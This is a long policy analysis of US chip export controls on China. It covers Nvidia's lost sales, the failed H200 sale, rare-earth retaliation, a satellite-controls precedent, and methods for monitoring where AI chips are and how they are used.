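Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks national advantage comes from using a technology widely rather than inventing it first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most of the economy and work well with other inventions. Electricity is the standard example. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Drezner, Wei and colleagues discuss his historical cases, and Ding replies.

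In Ding's account, Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanical engineers who could install machinery in one industry after another. Some of them trained at night lectures in mechanics' institutes. In the late nineteenth century, German chemists made the more celebrated discoveries, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts throughout manufacturing, and the United States overtook Britain. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s while Japan's challenge faded.

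These changes took decades, so a lead of seven months in invention would have made little difference. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the chip controls, uses Ding's book to argue that the AI race has no finish line. But Ding does not expect China to win. He thinks the United States is better placed to train the engineers that AI requires, and according to Lawfare's summary, he finds that China is weaker at adoption than most accounts suggest. Chips still matter under his theory, because a shortage that slows adoption would weaken the advantage he considers decisive.

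Ding's reviewers doubt how far the history applies. Drezner objects that analysts can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, although Ding points to methods that use patents to identify one early. Kang argues that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States, whereas China could match American output with a quarter of America's output per person. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, since its economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's, compared with about 65 per cent for China's now. There have been too few industrial revolutions to settle which of them is right.

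Wei and Solingen raise the most important difference between AI and earlier technologies, which is that AI may drive its own adoption by replacing workers. A factory owner who bought electric motors needed engineers to rearrange the plant around them. If an AI agent can connect itself to a company's records and learn its procedures, the company needs fewer engineers, and fewer still as agents improve. The country with the best models could then also adopt AI fastest. OpenAI's results suggest this is some way off, since its agents often need help even from the people who built them.

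### Which fields depend on chips

| Field | Scarcest input | Does a chip shortage hold China back? |
|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | Compute | Yes |
| Medicine | Patient data, trials and approval | Little |
| Robotics and manufacturing | Factories, parts and engineers | Little in production, more in training robots' models |
| Consumer services | Distribution | Partly, and more at home than abroad |

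American and Chinese AI companies already specialise in different fields. A RAND study from August 2026, reported in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), found that only about a fifth of AI developers in either country build general models. American developers are more concentrated in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese developers in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy. The study counted companies, so it does not show how many hospitals or factories use their products.

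A chip shortage does the most harm in software, because programming agents use a lot of computing power and customers notice small differences in the agents' ability. China is at a disadvantage in funding as well as chips. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

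Customers still buy cheap Chinese models. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the electronics company Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of releasing its first model. LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips, reached the top three on OpenRouter in June 2026. These figures overstate China's share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and many users of American models buy directly from the developer.

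Computing power helps medical researchers find candidate drugs, but faster chips do not shorten the years of patient trials that follow. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about vaccines, which people have to manufacture, distribute and inject however quickly AI designs them. A seven-month lead in models therefore makes little difference to when most patients benefit. It could matter more to drug companies, because patents go to whoever files first and last about 20 years. A company that finds a molecule a few months early can earn money from it long after the rival state's models have caught up.

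China's strength in robotics comes from its factories and suppliers. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Kyle Chan, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on their assembly lines. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, notes that the Chinese idea of "general AI" emphasises manufacturing productivity and models for particular industries. American firms still lead in self-driving technology and in the models that control robots, but they may struggle to produce robots in such numbers. China's lead so far is mainly in making robots, because most of the humanoids are too new to have raised productivity much.

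### Chinese models abroad

Consumer services depend on reaching users, and the United States and China compete for users mainly in other countries. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, examine why people choose one country's models over the other's, using RAND (2026) data on visits to American and Chinese chatbot websites in 135 countries from April 2024 to May 2025. They find that price matters little to most users, who can use free versions, and that Chinese models have largely caught up in the number of languages they support. Chinese diplomats promote AI in more countries than American diplomats do, but Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that this influences ordinary users.

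Website visits don't measure the main way Chinese models spread, because an open-weight model can run inside another company's product. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and its customers may never visit an Alibaba website. Kyle Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers have built more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Downloads overstate use, however, because they are free and many lead to no regular use.

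A chip shortage in China does little to stop this kind of spread, because foreign users supply the hardware. American companies, however, make far more from selling their closed models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) treats open models as a source of Chinese influence and recommends more American support for them, as well as recalibrating export controls. A longer lag would help the United States here only if users abroad wanted the best model enough to pay for it.

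### A rival that is behind in models and ahead in use

Suppose a rival's models are seven months behind the leader's, but its hospitals take 24 months to put a new model into general use, while the leader's take 36. The leader's hospitals would be using today's best model in 36 months. The rival would have an equally good model in seven months, and its hospitals would be using it 24 months later, or 31 months from now. The rival's patients would therefore benefit five months sooner.

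The leader still has the best models and the benefits of having them first, such as patents and customers who will pay for the best. It also leads in AI research, because a laboratory can use its own model as soon as it is ready, so a rival cannot make up for a year's lag by adopting models faster. Programmers adopt new models almost as quickly. The rival can lead only where adoption is slow, as in hospitals, factories and government offices, but these workplaces affect far more people than AI laboratories do.

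Denial can change this result. If export controls account for four of the seven months, removing them would extend the rival's lead in use from five months to nine. If the controls stayed and a chip shortage delayed the rival's hospitals by six months, the leader's hospitals would be one month ahead. Even without that shortage, the leader would be a year ahead in use if full research automation lengthened the rival's lag in models to two years.

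The example assumes that the rival adopts AI much faster, but there is little evidence that China does so across its economy, and Ding expects China to adopt it more slowly. A Chinese head start is most plausible in manufacturing because of China's strength in robotics, and a few months' lag in language models also matters least there.

### Whether strict controls depend on superintelligence

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the case for the strictest controls depends on how close the world is to superintelligence, or AI that substantially surpasses people at every mental task. If it is only a few years away and requires the best chips, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. Otherwise, strict controls mostly cost American firms sales and leave the Chinese market to Chinese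 chipmakers. Jake Sullivan, who favours tighter controls, and Tal Feldman had also written a month earlier that the policy choice depends largely on this question.

Brookings then sided with looser controls because AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall". That claim was already wrong when Brookings published it on 26 February 2026. The frontier on Epoch AI's index was rising much faster than its average pace, and Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview two days earlier. The 26-fold rise in the share of Anthropic's research led by AI came in the following months. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

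Brookings' claim that language models are commodities that compete on price is better supported, as the demand for cheap Chinese models suggests. Fast progress also does not prove that superintelligence is near. In Tadepalli's simulations, self-sustaining acceleration is about as likely as not, and Naam's figures suggest that even automating research may take longer than the laboratories expect.

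The argument also makes too much depend on superintelligence. A chip shortage can slow a rival's adoption even if models improve only gradually. And superintelligence would justify the controls only if they were working when it arrived. If full research automation comes around 2028, as OpenAI plans, China will probably still be short of chips, and a lead that is worth little today could become very valuable. If it comes well after 2030, Chinese factories may have made up much of the shortage.

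## What denial costs, and the case for selling instead

The fifth premise of the argument for denial is that a lead is worth more than it costs and more than the alternatives would yield. Lost chip sales have cost the United States little so far, because customers elsewhere have bought nearly everything Nvidia could make. Retaliatory Chinese limits on exports of rare earths and other minerals could cost far more. The main alternative is to sell China chips a step behind the best. Washington tried this in 2026 with Nvidia's H200, but the attempt failed, mostly because the Chinese government did not want its companies to depend on American chips.

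### Lost sales and the research they would have paid for

Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024 from the H20, the weaker chip it made for China, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). It wrote off $5.5 billion when the US government began requiring licences for the chip in April 2025. Jensen Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, warned that Nvidia needed access to China to remain competitive, according to Fortune (2025).

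A year later, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled with almost no sales to China, rising from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The company expects $130 billion in the next quarter, a forecast that assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Huang's $50 billion would have been about 22 per cent of Nvidia's yearly sales at the late-2025 rate, but about 11 per cent at the latest rate.

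Even 11 per cent overstates the loss. Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that it was short of memory and foundry capacity and that cloud companies had sold out. While supply is that short, most chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China go to another buyer. The loss will grow if demand elsewhere weakens.

The research argument is even weaker for Nvidia. Its operating expenses, including research, were 8 per cent of revenue in the October quarter. At that rate, an extra $50 billion of sales would support about $4 billion of spending a year. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in that quarter, so it isn't holding back research for lack of money. Makers of chip-making machines are more exposed to lost Chinese sales. Applied Materials made 37 per cent of its sales in China in its 2024 financial year, and it can't redirect a machine ordered for a Chinese plant as easily as Nvidia can redirect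 a chip.

The November 2026 rule on remote access may cost Nvidia more than the earlier controls did. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports a forecast from the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress answered that orders waiting for newer chips would make up the difference. At $50,000 a chip, Jefferies' range equals 0.9 million to 1.2 million chips. Many of those would have served Chinese customers, so a large loss for Nvidia would also be a sign that the rule was working.

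Castro (2026), president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations, is more concerned with the long run. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, he argues that every customer who has to leave American platforms helps to pay for a competing one, and he names Huawei as the main beneficiary. His account of where the money goes is fair, but Huawei is short of memory rather than customers, so it can't yet make many more chips to meet extra demand. Castro's argument will matter more once Chinese factories can meet that demand, probably around the end of the decade.

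### Compliance, and the countries in between

Large companies can handle the paperwork, but it is a heavier burden for small chip designers because foundries and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule limits the ways to rebut that presumption for designers that lack "approved" or "authorized" status. A start-up with a harmless product may therefore wait longer for its chips than Nvidia does.

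Under the same rule, a Malaysian operator needs a licence for chips that an American company building in the same country can get without one. That saves American firms trouble, but it gives Malaysia a commercial grievance as well as a diplomatic one. Brookings warns that extending chip controls to third countries would mainly isolate American companies from the world market. The technology analyst Timothy B. Lee made a similar objection to the AI Diffusion Rule, predicting that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese chips to avoid the licensing.

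They have little chance to do so yet. Huawei cannot even satisfy its customers at home, and Europe's plans for independence are at an early stage. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the €30 billion planned for the European Union's AI "gigafactories" is unfunded, and those sites would probably run on American chips anyway.

Friction with the countries that make the machines could do more damage. Chatham House argues that Washington's reversals leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan their industries. Dutch and Japanese companies give up sales to China when their governments match American controls. Those governments have a harder time defending the sacrifice at home when Washington is licensing Nvidia's chips to China and taking a share of the proceeds. Losing Dutch cooperation on lithography would hurt the United States more than losing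 Nvidia's Chinese revenue for any single quarter.

### Retaliation and rare earths

On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China made its most direct reply to the chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips, optical fibre and flame retardants, among other things.

The rare-earth controls had more mixed causes. China introduced them in April 2025, days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. In October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its Entity List to affiliates of listed firms, China expanded the controls, "dramatically widening their scope" according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It is reasonable to attribute the April controls mostly to tariffs and much of the October expansion to US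 export controls.

Both governments then suspended their newest measures under a trade deal and have renewed the suspensions for short periods. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the Chinese suspension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs*, reports that Washington kept its affiliates rule suspended. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that in late November, Beijing extended to 27 January 2027 a separate suspension of restrictions on exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the US.

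That last extension came days after the American rule on remote access took effect, so Beijing did not immediately use these minerals to retaliate against the tightest new control in years, though it may have been waiting. Both suspensions expire in January, before the 17 February deadline for existing data centres to get licences.

A widely cited US Geological Survey estimate puts the loss to American output from a 30 per cent cut in the gallium supply at about $602 billion. If denial raises the chance of such a cut by one percentage point, the expected cost is $6 billion. At ten points it is $60 billion, more than Huang's whole Chinese market. Nobody knows how much denial raises the chance, but these figures suggest that a government considering a new control should worry less about Nvidia's sales than about how Beijing will respond.

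Retaliation also weakens the controls themselves, an effect that doesn't appear in trade figures. Washington gave up the rule on affiliates to keep Chinese minerals coming. That rule would have made it harder for listed companies to buy through subsidiaries, so some of the leakage in the controls already results from US dependence on those minerals.

### How controlled sale is supposed to work

Under a controlled sale, the leader sells chips to its rival that are good enough to be worth buying but a step behind its own. The seller earns revenue, and the rival's developers keep writing software for the seller's hardware, which for Nvidia means CUDA. Chinese chipmakers lose the customers whose money and feedback would have improved their products. If relations worsen, the seller can stop deliveries, and the buyer has to replace its chips and the software it spent years writing for them.

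This works only if the buyer wants the chips, stays dependent on them and believes that the seller could cut it off. These conditions pull against one another. Suppose that American chips are worth *b* dollars a year more to a buyer than the best alternative, that a sudden cut-off would cost the buyer *S*, and that the chance of a cut-off in any year is *q*. Depending on the seller makes sense only if

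b > q × S

If *b* is $10 billion and *S* is $40 billion, the buyer should accept if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 25 per cent a year. A larger *S* gives the seller more leverage, but it also means the seller has to look more reliable before the buyer will accept.

Unlike its companies, the buyer's government also values a domestic chip industry, which gains little if everyone buys Nvidia's products. If *d* is the yearly value of that industry's extra growth, the government will approve only if *b* is greater than *q* × *S* + *d*. ByteDance can therefore want American chips while Beijing refuses them, even though both face the same price and risk.

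### What happened to the H200

By late 2025, American policy had already made *q* look high. Washington had allowed sales of the H20, restricted them and then, within months, promised to license them again. Chinese officials then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and sales fell to almost nothing. VectorShift's summary puts them at about $50 million in the October 2025 quarter, while the H20 had earned over $12 billion the year before. Brookings writes that Nvidia never sold any after the Chinese warning, which is slightly too strong.

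In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H20 but weaker than the current Blackwell generation. The chips were to travel through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. The government approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but by mid-May 2026 none had bought a chip. Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" because they wanted to develop their own.

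Brookings concluded in June that American companies had lost the Chinese market for good. Its best evidence is China's earlier treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s China refused to let them process domestic payments, although their networks were better than that of the local company, UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard got its licence only in 2020 and handled its first domestic payment in 2024. By then UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals. Brookings argues that Chinese officials are again accepting worse service for some years to have a strong domestic supplier later.

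Beijing relented a little, granting import licences case by case. American licences covered more buyers by July, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). Each company's American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). They were meant to go to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the power for them. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts.

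Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products in the quarter to October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November, Kress, who was running the company after Huang's resignation, announced that the shipments had ended. Huang returned a week later, but the shipments have not resumed so far. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) reports that Nvidia still forecasts no data-centre revenue from China, and that Trump opposes letting China have Blackwell chips.

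The H200 sold in small numbers for about one quarter. If the price was around $30,000, the $2.4 billion bought 80,000 chips, equal to about 4 per cent of the computing power China had at the end of 2025. By the formula for leakage, that shortened China's delay by six to ten days. The sales made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, and the tariff would have raised about $600 million for the Treasury. They were far too small to test either the fears of the plan's opponents or the hopes of its supporters.

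The plan failed to meet its own conditions, starting with demand. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government mostly did not let them buy. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News. Until November, the companies could also rent Blackwell chips abroad, which was a better option. Dependence on the H200 never had time to form, so nobody can say whether it would have lasted. The United States did have the power to cut off supply. Chinese buyers had seen it do so with the H20, without any particular Chinese action to explain the timing. But buyers have no reason to change their behavior if they may be cut off whatever they do.

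If ten companies had each bought 100,000 chips in a full-scale sale, Nvidia would have received about $30 billion, and China's end-2025 stock of computing power would have grown by half. That would have shortened China's delay by about two months if its effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or three and a half months if it grows fourfold. Nvidia would therefore have received between $9 billion and $15 billion for each month of lead the United States gave up. The net gain would have been smaller, because many of the chips would have used memory and factory time that Nvidia needed for other customers.

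Whether $9 billion is a good price depends on what a month is worth. It looks generous for models that write advertising copy, but it is far too low if AI systems are about to take over AI research.

### Renting through American clouds

The more permissive policy in Rhodium Group's scenarios is a different kind of controlled sale, in which Chinese companies rent American chips from large American cloud companies instead of buying them.

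Renting out chips gives the seller more control than exporting them. A Chinese owner can run an H200 for years after relations break down, but a cloud company can close an account the same day. Renting also serves US commercial interests better. If Chinese customers moved from Malaysian data centres to American-run ones, the American operators would buy the chips that the November rule stops Nvidia from selling to their competitors, which would reduce the loss Jefferies forecast.

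For the Chinese government these are reasons to refuse, since *S* is larger when the whole service can stop overnight. Yet Chinese laboratories rented foreign computing power on a large scale, and Moonshot came to depend on it, while Beijing was holding up H200 chips at the border. One likely reason is that rented chips never pass through Chinese customs. Another is that companies could choose among many providers in several countries, so no single government seemed able to cut off their access. The November rule took away that assurance. If the only legal providers were American, Beijing might treat renting as it treated the H200.

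Like strict denial, the plan works only if Washington first stops smuggling and unregulated renting, because companies that can get computing power without supervision have little reason to accept the plan's terms. Supporters of strict controls can fairly ask why Washington should sell at all if it can stop both. The best answer is that China may retaliate less if its companies still have a legal source.

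### A threat that weakens with use

A threat to cut off supplies is strongest before it is carried out, because a cutoff gives the target a strong reason to find a substitute. Washington began cutting Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Huawei has recovered in phones, where a somewhat worse chip is acceptable, but it is still far behind in AI chips, so Brookings goes too far in presenting this as a full recovery.

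Supporters of controlled sale conclude that the United States should have kept its threat in reserve. An example shows when they are right. Suppose the target needs ten years of ordinary effort to replace the leader's chips, and a cut-off makes it work twice as fast. If the leader cuts supplies at once, the target has its own chips after five years. If the leader waits four years, six years of ordinary work remain, and the target finishes in three. The shortage then lasts three years instead of five, but it covers the two years from year five to year seven, when an immediate cut-off would no longer have had any effect.

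If year zero was 2022, an immediate ban loses its effect in 2027 and a delayed one in 2029. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, so the later years could matter most. On these numbers, the October 2022 controls came too early.

The example depends on the target not hurrying until the ban arrives. If the target already expects a ban and works at full speed from the start, it finishes in year five either way, and a leader that waits causes only one year of shortage instead of five. China was already pursuing self-reliance before the controls, which supports acting early, but the controls probably sped up that effort, which is a reason to wait. Going back to selling would not slow the effort, because Chinese planners now know that the supply can stop.

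China faces the same problem with its minerals. In July 2025, three months after the first rare-earth controls, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years to build, so Beijing's threat is still strong, but it too will be weaker in the future.

### Satellites after 1999

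American companies built most of the world's commercial communications satellites in the mid-1990s and sometimes launched them on cheap Chinese rockets. After launches failed in 1995 and 1996, the manufacturers Hughes and Loral helped Chinese engineers understand the causes. Members of Congress feared the advice would also improve Chinese missiles, so Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use rules to the State Department's stricter munitions rules, starting in March 1999.

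The munitions rules applied to allies too. A European company that wanted an American satellite had to wait for State Department approval before the engineers could discuss the design in detail, and wait again for approval of later changes. According to the industry's trade association, the American share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue averaged about 63 per cent in the three years before the new rules and about 42 per cent in the years after. Another industry figure, which covers only exports, shows the American share falling from about three-quarters in 1995 to a quarter in 2005, but four of those ten years came before the new rules.

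Manufacturers blamed the rules for the decline, but the timing alone is weak evidence for that. Sceptics pointed out that telecommunications investment collapsed after 2000, and that European manufacturers had merged into stronger companies with government support. Market shares also fluctuate because the industry may sell only 20 large satellites in a year, so each order accounts for about 5 percentage points.

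There is better evidence that the rules cost American companies money. The European company that became Thales Alenia Space advertised a satellite with no parts under American munitions controls, a product nobody would have designed without the rules, and China launched one in 2007. In a government survey that year, American space companies attributed about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales to the controls, about twelve times the roughly $50 million they reported in compliance costs.

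Nvidia's customers have no equivalent of Thales to turn to, so American chipmakers should keep their share of the world market for longer than the satellite makers did. The new licences for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries are the closest parallel to the satellite controls, because companies there are ordinary customers that American sellers could lose. Most of the damage to the satellite industry came from controls on sales to such customers, not from the loss of China. Congress acknowledged this in a law signed in January 2013, which let the President ease the rules. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, but the ban on exporting them to China stayed.

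## Monitoring chips and data centres instead of blocking them

Monitoring could replace much of the licensing that the United States now requires for chip sales to countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, because software can already check roughly where a chip is. It cannot yet replace the ban on selling China the best chips. A chip sold lawfully to a Chinese company is supposed to be in China, so the seller would need to know how the company uses it, and hardware that could reliably report this is years away.

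Better monitoring in third countries would still be valuable. It could spare ordinary customers there from needing licences and stop the smuggling that undermines both strict denial and Rhodium Group's rental plan.

### What works today

Ansari grades 20 monitoring and enforcement methods by how ready they are. "Currently deployable" methods exist at least as working prototypes. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no new science. Methods that require research and development are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" methods are only ideas.

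| Method | What it observes | Who must cooperate | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chips rented, hours, network and power use | Cloud companies | Deployable | Miss privately owned data centres |
| Identity checks on customers | Who rents, who owns the customer, stated purpose | Cloud companies | Near-term | Customers can split work among providers |
| Chip registers | Declared owner and site of each chip | Designers, sellers and owners | Near-term | Entries can be false or out of date |
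| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | Owner and host government | Deployable | Takes many staff and is not continuous |
| Location checks | Greatest possible distance from a known server | Designer and owner | Near-term in software | Do not show who uses the chip, or for what |
| Signed usage reports | How much the chip computes, perhaps for what | Designer and owner | Research needed | Owner can attack the hardware |
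| Licences that expire | Whether the chip still has permission to run | Designer and buyer | Research needed | Buyers fear a foreign off-switch |
| Power and heat | Rough size of a data centre | Nobody, for satellite images | Deployable | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |

Almost everything that works today observes chips from outside or uses records that companies already keep.

### Checking who rents the chips

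Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for them. With identity checks, they would also know who each customer is and who ultimately owns it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for such checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The November 2026 rule makes these checks more important, because operators now have to know which customers are Chinese. Even if they do, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, staying below the rule's limit of about 760 at each one, and have 7,000 chips for serving users. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. That would catch this company only if the ten operators shared their totals.

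Splitting a training run across sites is harder, but start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread over several continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are still far smaller than frontier models such as DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but the method could eventually make large training runs much harder to detect.

Providers can also try to infer what a customer is doing. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If 20 of 1,000 jobs broke the rules and the software classified 95 per cent of both kinds correctly, it would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 legitimate jobs. The tests did not include customers trying to hide their work. The software also had to separate AI training only from other computing, which is easier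 than distinguishing the AI that the November rule restricts from the recommender systems that it exempts.

Chatham House recommends combining identity checks with limits on training compute and on how people use finished models, since a rival would find it harder to evade all three. It warns that if each country acts alone, customers will move to the country with the weakest checks.

### Registers and inspections

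A register gives each chip an identifier and records who owns it and where it is. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips of the necessary quality in 2023, so each chip's first entry is easy to get right. Later entries depend on owners reporting sales and moves honestly, so somebody has to check their reports.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips, but 500 of them have gone to China. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, picked at random by identifier from the register, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60). Without a register, the owner could fill the gaps with borrowed or broken chips.

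Inspections also work better unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can bring missing chips back for the day. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill for requiring only "periodic" audits. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound. Nuclear inspectors already make short-notice visits.

### The location check, worked through

In a location check, a landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends a chip a random number and times the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key before returning it. The chip's owner cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is different each time.

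A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel both ways, so if the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the landmark sent the message, the chip's distance is at most

200 × t / 2 = 100 × t km

A reply by cable within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the checker. Winding cables, busy equipment and deliberate delay all lengthen the reply time, which widens the area where the chip could be. An owner could delay replies from a chip in Malaysia until the checker can't rule out China, but couldn't make a chip in China reply fast enough to prove it was in Malaysia. Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a checker who suspected a special radio link would have to allow for 1,500 km.

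How useful this is depends on the distance to the border. Cables do not run straight, so the last column of the table assumes that the cable route is twice the straight-line distance and that equipment adds one millisecond. Under these assumptions, a chip *x* km away can prove only that it is within 2*x* + 100 km.

| Landmark | Approximate distance to China | Reply needed to rule out China | Farthest an honest chip can be from the landmark |
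|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,970 km | 19.7 milliseconds | 935 km |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 milliseconds | 365 km |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 milliseconds | 20 km |

One landmark in Singapore could thus clear most data centres in Singapore and peninsular Malaysia, whereas each data centre in Hanoi would need one very close by. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. But one millisecond of equipment delay adds 100 km to the uncertainty, so the method cannot show which side of a border a warehouse is on.

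Ansari relays an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key and sign the replies. The check locates whichever device holds the key, so it works only if the key stays in that area. The owner must also connect the chip to a network. A missing reply gives inspectors a reason to visit, but it does not prove smuggling, since some lawful data centres are isolated for security.

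### Usage reports and licences that expire

To sell chips to China under conditions on their use, the seller would need reports from the chips themselves. The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations and the data it moves. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's internal software might alter them.

Stronger designs would pass all the chip's data through a separate processor in a sealed case, or spread thousands of small security circuits over the chip. The circuits would take up little space, since ten thousand of them with 40,000 transistors each would total 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Protecting them against physical attack would take more space, and Ansari doubts that the published designs allow enough for it.

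A signed report also has to cover the whole training run. The H100's protected area can be used to verify work on one chip, but frontier models are trained on tens of thousands. Researchers have proposed saving copies of a model at intervals during training, so that an inspector can rerun a few segments and compare the results. Nobody has yet shown that this is both secure and efficient at that scale.

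The same hardware could enforce limits. Under one proposal, a chip must renew a digital licence periodically and drops to 1 per cent of its speed if the licence expires. A smuggled cluster of 10,000 chips would do the work of 100 once its licences expired. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so there is a commercial precedent, but there is not yet protection against an owner with a laboratory who tries to bypass the limits. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine such licences with registers and customer checks in a plan for halting dangerous training runs. They acknowledge that the hardware is not ready.

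Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be perfectly tamper-proof. A state laboratory can open a chip and change its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would cost too much. For an agreement between governments, it may be enough that tampering leaves marks an inspector can find. A flaw that can be exploited in every chip of the same design, or a back door added at the factory, would be much worse than tampering with single chips.

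Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to get it into widespread use. If they began in January 2027, metering would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then Chinese factories may have made up much of the shortage, and Chinese buyers would have less reason to accept chips that report on them.

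### Watching from outside

Outsiders can estimate the size of a large data centre from its heat and electricity use. Huawei's Horinger site, for example, would need at least 110 megawatts if its chips were as efficient as H100s, which they probably are not. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared site by its heat, and power meter readings roughly indicate the amount of computing inside if the grid operator shares them.

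Smaller sites are harder to identify by their power use. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. The 760 or so H100s that the November rule allows would need about one megawatt, which a factory or an ordinary data centre could easily draw. Power use also does not show whether a site is running AI, climate simulations or financial models. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms.

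Observation from outside China is better for estimating how much computing power the country has than for catching diverted chips. It needs no Chinese cooperation, and it could narrow the wide range of smuggling estimates. Satellite images can also show new chip plants under construction, which would give Washington some warning that its control over the chip supply was weakening.

### The Chip Security Act

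The main American attempt to require monitoring is US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which members introduced in May of that year. They presented it partly as a way to sell more chips, suggesting that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

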